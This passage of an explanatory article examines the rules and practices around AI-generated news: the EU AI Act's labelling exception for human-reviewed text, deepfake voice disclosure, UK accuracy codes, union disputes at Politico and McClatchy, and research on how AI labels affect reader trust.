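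The law does not require publishers to name the person who checked the text. A publishing company can hold editorial responsibility, and its identity and contact details should be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. Journalists working under their employer's instructions do not bear the labelling duty, because the employer counts as the AI system's user, or "deployer" in the Act. The employer remains the deployer when freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its control.

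A company that only distributes someone else's AI text, and has no authority over how the AI was used, is not a deployer. An EU newspaper that printed a supplement like "Heat Index" without knowing about the AI might therefore have no labelling duty, although readers would still see the newspaper's name on it.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help organisations comply. Media companies that sign it may use their existing editorial procedures to claim the exception (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff they devote to review. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signing gives them a recognised way to demonstrate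 compliance, but it does not create a legal presumption that they have complied.

The code does not require anyone to document the review of an individual text. There is a good reason for this, since a compulsory record of every editorial decision could threaten a newsroom's confidential sources and its independence from the state. But without such a record, an authority investigating an unlabelled article may find only a general policy and an editor's assurance that she read it, and would have difficulty proving it if she had approved the article after ten seconds.

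Veronika Macurova Krizova, a lawyer at Czech Television who took part in the code's working groups, told the Reuters Institute that she is sceptical about how the exception will work in practice. She said a journalist can easily go one step further with AI and end up with "an almost ready final piece". The journalist then only has to check it, and a busy one can skip the sources without anyone noticing. She sees this as a reason to value public service media and their professional standards, but her worry applies to any newsroom, including the one at her own public broadcaster.

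A newsroom could keep more records than the code requires, such as a private log of how long each review took and which sources the reviewer opened.

### A reviewed script in a cloned voice

The exception for reviewed text does not cover "deepfakes", which the AI Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a radio station uses a realistic clone of a presenter's voice to read the news, the audio could meet this definition.

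Suppose the duty editor carefully reviews the Mill Bridge script and the station then broadcasts it in a cloned voice. Her review may remove any need to label the text, but the station must still disclose the cloned voice. Under the code, an audio deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, and long broadcasts should repeat it where appropriate. Programmes that are evidently artistic or satirical may disclose deepfakes less intrusively, but this exception does not cover an ordinary news bulletin.

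Euskadi Irratia ran its experiment with cloned voices in 2024, before the rule applied. A station that repeated it today and explained it only afterwards, online, would risk breaking the law even if journalists had checked every word.

### Rules about accuracy

Older media rules are closer to what readers probably expect from a responsible editor, because they cover what a newsroom publishes and how it handles mistakes.

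The British broadcasting regulator Ofcom requires news to be "reported with due accuracy", meaning accuracy appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Broadcasters should normally acknowledge significant mistakes and correct them on air quickly. The company that holds the broadcasting licence is responsible for these duties. It cannot transfer them to a software supplier, and a human sign-off does not remove them.

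The press regulator IPSO enforces the Editors' Code for British publishers that have joined it. The code requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. They must also distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact.

Human review helps a publisher show that it took care, which is the first of these duties. A newspaper that copied the wrong reopening date from an apparently reliable press release might persuade IPSO that its check was adequate, but it would still have to correct the mistake if it was significant. It would have more trouble persuading IPSO if it had printed "Years of neglect have closed Mill Bridge" as its own statement, because a checker who compared the text with the original article would have seen who said it.

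Audience members can complain about an error under both systems, whether a person or a model introduced it. But regulators usually act after publication and depend heavily on people noticing mistakes.

### Human oversight as a contractual promise

Employees can also make human oversight an enforceable right through a union contract. The American news organisation Politico had a contract with its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, that required 60 days' notice before it introduced AI that would substantially affect their work. The contract also required human oversight and compliance with journalistic ethics when AI helped with newsgathering.

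During the 2024 presidential campaign, Politico published AI-generated live summaries of political events. It later offered paying subscribers a tool that produced policy reports. The union took the case to arbitration, and in late 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had violated the agreement. The decision showed that the union could enforce the promise, but a subscriber who received a faulty report had no rights under the staff contract.

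The NY FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in the New York legislature in February 2026, would as introduced require both a disclaimer on news content substantially created by generative AI and a review by an employee with editorial control before publication. A label under those terms would not imply that nobody had checked the text. In the EU, by contrast, a genuine review can replace the label.

### Names on stories that reporters did not write

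McClatchy's AI rewrites create a different problem, because they carry the original reporters' bylines. TheWrap reported, according to Straight Arrow, that the company has used these names even when the reporters had no part in creating the new version.

Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, defended the tool by saying, "We need more stories, and we need more inventory." He predicted that journalists who experiment with it will "win", while those who are "defiant will fall behind". One argument for the bylines is that the new version depends on the reporter's interviews and research, so publishing it without her name would hide where the facts came from.

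Unions at the Miami Herald, The Kansas City Star and The Sacramento Bee have filed grievances. Straight Arrow warns that reporters could have to answer for false or slanderous statements in AI-written articles that carry their bylines.

A reporter whose old article went into the tool can usually explain where the article's facts came from. But if she never saw the new version, she can't explain why it dropped a qualification or combined two witnesses, and she had no chance to stop it. She may not even have the authority to correct it. She can still lose a source's trust or hear from angry readers because of it.

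Reporters at the Bee are supposed to review the new version. If she did so, with enough time and the freedom to refuse, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for what she approved. Nelson's remark about defiant journalists makes it doubtful that she was free to refuse.

The EU guidelines divide responsibility more sensibly, since they treat the employer as the user of the AI and allow the company to hold editorial responsibility. But readers still mainly see the byline, so it would be more accurate to credit both the reporter who gathered the facts and the person who approved the AI version. If nobody will take the second credit, the publisher has a good reason not to run the story.

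### Labels, trust and accuracy

Telling readers that a news story was generated by AI can reduce their trust. In an experiment first released in 2023, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans real AI-generated news stories, some labelled as such. On average, people considered the labelled news less trustworthy, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted news more and those who knew more about journalism.

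Listing the sources used to generate the article largely removed the effect. This gives newsrooms that restrict their models to approved sources a reason to show readers those sources. But a list can reassure readers even when the sources do not support the text, as with the "ceremonial citations" in the EBU study, and few readers will open every link to check.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2024. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether AI or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Altay and Gilardi traced it to participants' assumption that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

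The two experiments suggest that readers would be less suspicious if a label explained what people had contributed. They measured opinions about text, so they do not show that human review makes news more accurate. Attitudes may also have changed as AI has become more common in newsrooms.

Labels under the EU's code should likewise show that AI generated or altered the content, not whether the content is trustworthy, so readers still have to work out whether the facts are right. When the EU tested possible icons in several member states, versions with a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand.

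A publisher that relies on the exception can omit the label, so readers can't tell from a missing label whether an article was written entirely by a human or drafted by AI and approved by an editor. Another publisher may review its AI drafts just as carefully but label them anyway to be open with readers. If labels reduce trust, readers may prefer the first publisher even though both reviewed their drafts equally carefully. They may also trust the second no more than a site that labels unreviewed text.

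A note saying that an editor reviewed the article would help readers tell the careful publisher from that site, but not from a careless publisher. Suppose 2% of AI drafts contain an error. If the editor misses 10% of these, one published article in 500 is faulty. If she barely reads the drafts and misses 90%, about one in 56 is faulty. Both newsrooms can print the same note, so readers have no reason to trust one more than the other unless the newsroom also publishes how many errors its editors miss.
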